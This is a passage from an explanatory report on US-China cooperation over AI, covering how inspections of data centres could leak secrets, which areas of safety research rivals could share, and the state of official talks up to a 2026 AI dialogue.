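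An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn what security equipment protects them and where it is weak. A list of sites would help spies and, in a war, an air force. Even small leaks could matter in Aarne and Petrie's example, where a leader gets a payoff of 1.1 from a treaty and 1.08 from racing. If the leader expects inspections to reduce its treaty payoff by more than the 0.02 difference through lost secrets, it will refuse a treaty that both sides would otherwise prefer.

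How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian equipment and a country's economy does not depend on it. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman, who also use this work, think a superintelligence project would be a better candidate, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet rely on its product. They suggest keeping such training sites separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors at one would learn little about the other.

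Separating commercial AI work from work on superintelligence may be harder than expected. American companies train their best commercial models in very large data centres, and a training run that leads to superintelligence might look much like the one before it. Inspectors would then be examining some of the most valuable commercial property in the United States.

States can limit what an inspection reveals by agreeing on exactly what it will measure. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI. An equivalent check might confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the data, the method or the quality of the result. That could also avoid the danger in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, because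 each side would learn that the other was complying but not how close the race was.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals have sometimes helped each other make dangerous technology safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early versions were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Later in the Cold War, the two countries worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

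To find comparable topics in AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of sharing: it could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than the state that shares, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage. They judged sharing to be easier in two areas and harder in two others.

| Area | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Easier | They mostly confirm known claims and need not improve a model |
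| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting AI accidents | Easier | They mostly write down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software | Harder | A rival could use the same tools to build more capable systems |
| Methods of testing models | Harder | They can reveal how to get more out of a model, or what a state fears |

Testing is sensitive because evaluators need techniques to find out the most a model can do, and a rival that learns a new technique can use it at once to improve its own systems. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. The two governments could start with tests for false or biased answers, which carry less risk than tests for hacking ability.

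Verification research is probably the best place to begin cooperating, because both sides need to trust the tools it produces. If American engineers designed a checking device alone, their Chinese counterparts would look for a hidden flaw and might never be convinced there was none. Working together would let each side question every design choice, but it would also give each side a chance to plant a flaw, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

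American and Chinese scientists already write more AI research together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. However, most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author, and academics can write a paper together without their governments approving a treaty.

### Where the official talks stand

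Governments have moved more slowly than academics. American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. Officials from the two countries held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered one use of AI that both countries already had good reason to avoid, and it did not limit what either could develop.

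Talks resumed at the highest level when Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

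An incident channel could help a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack. It could also lower tension without requiring either side to reveal how good its systems are. Each government would still have to rely on its own intelligence or negotiate inspections to find out how many chips the other has, or whether it has stopped a particular kind of training.
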